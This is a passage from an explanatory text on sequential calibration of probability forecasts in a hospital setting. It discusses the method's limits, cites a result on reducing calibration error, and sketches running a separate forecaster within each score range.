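- **Usefulness.** The basic method looks only at past forecasts and outcomes, and ignores the patient's record. A forecaster may even do better by giving probabilities it knows to be slightly wrong. If the opponent just flips fair coins, always forecasting 0.5 gives a total distance from calibration of order √T. Qiao and Zheng show that shifting later forecasts a little to offset earlier errors reduces the total to at most order (log T)^1.5.

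The method also needs the outcome of each case before the next forecast, so late or missing outcomes weaken the guarantee. It may give two identical patients different probabilities.

A hospital could make the forecasts more useful by keeping its model and running a separate sequential forecaster in each of ten score ranges. With 10,000 patients spread evenly, each forecaster would get 1,000 cases, and the limit on the ECE in each range would be about 0.10. If the patients come from a stable source and an intercept is enough to correct the model's error, fitting one to 1,000 labeled cases leaves a typical error of only about 0.013.
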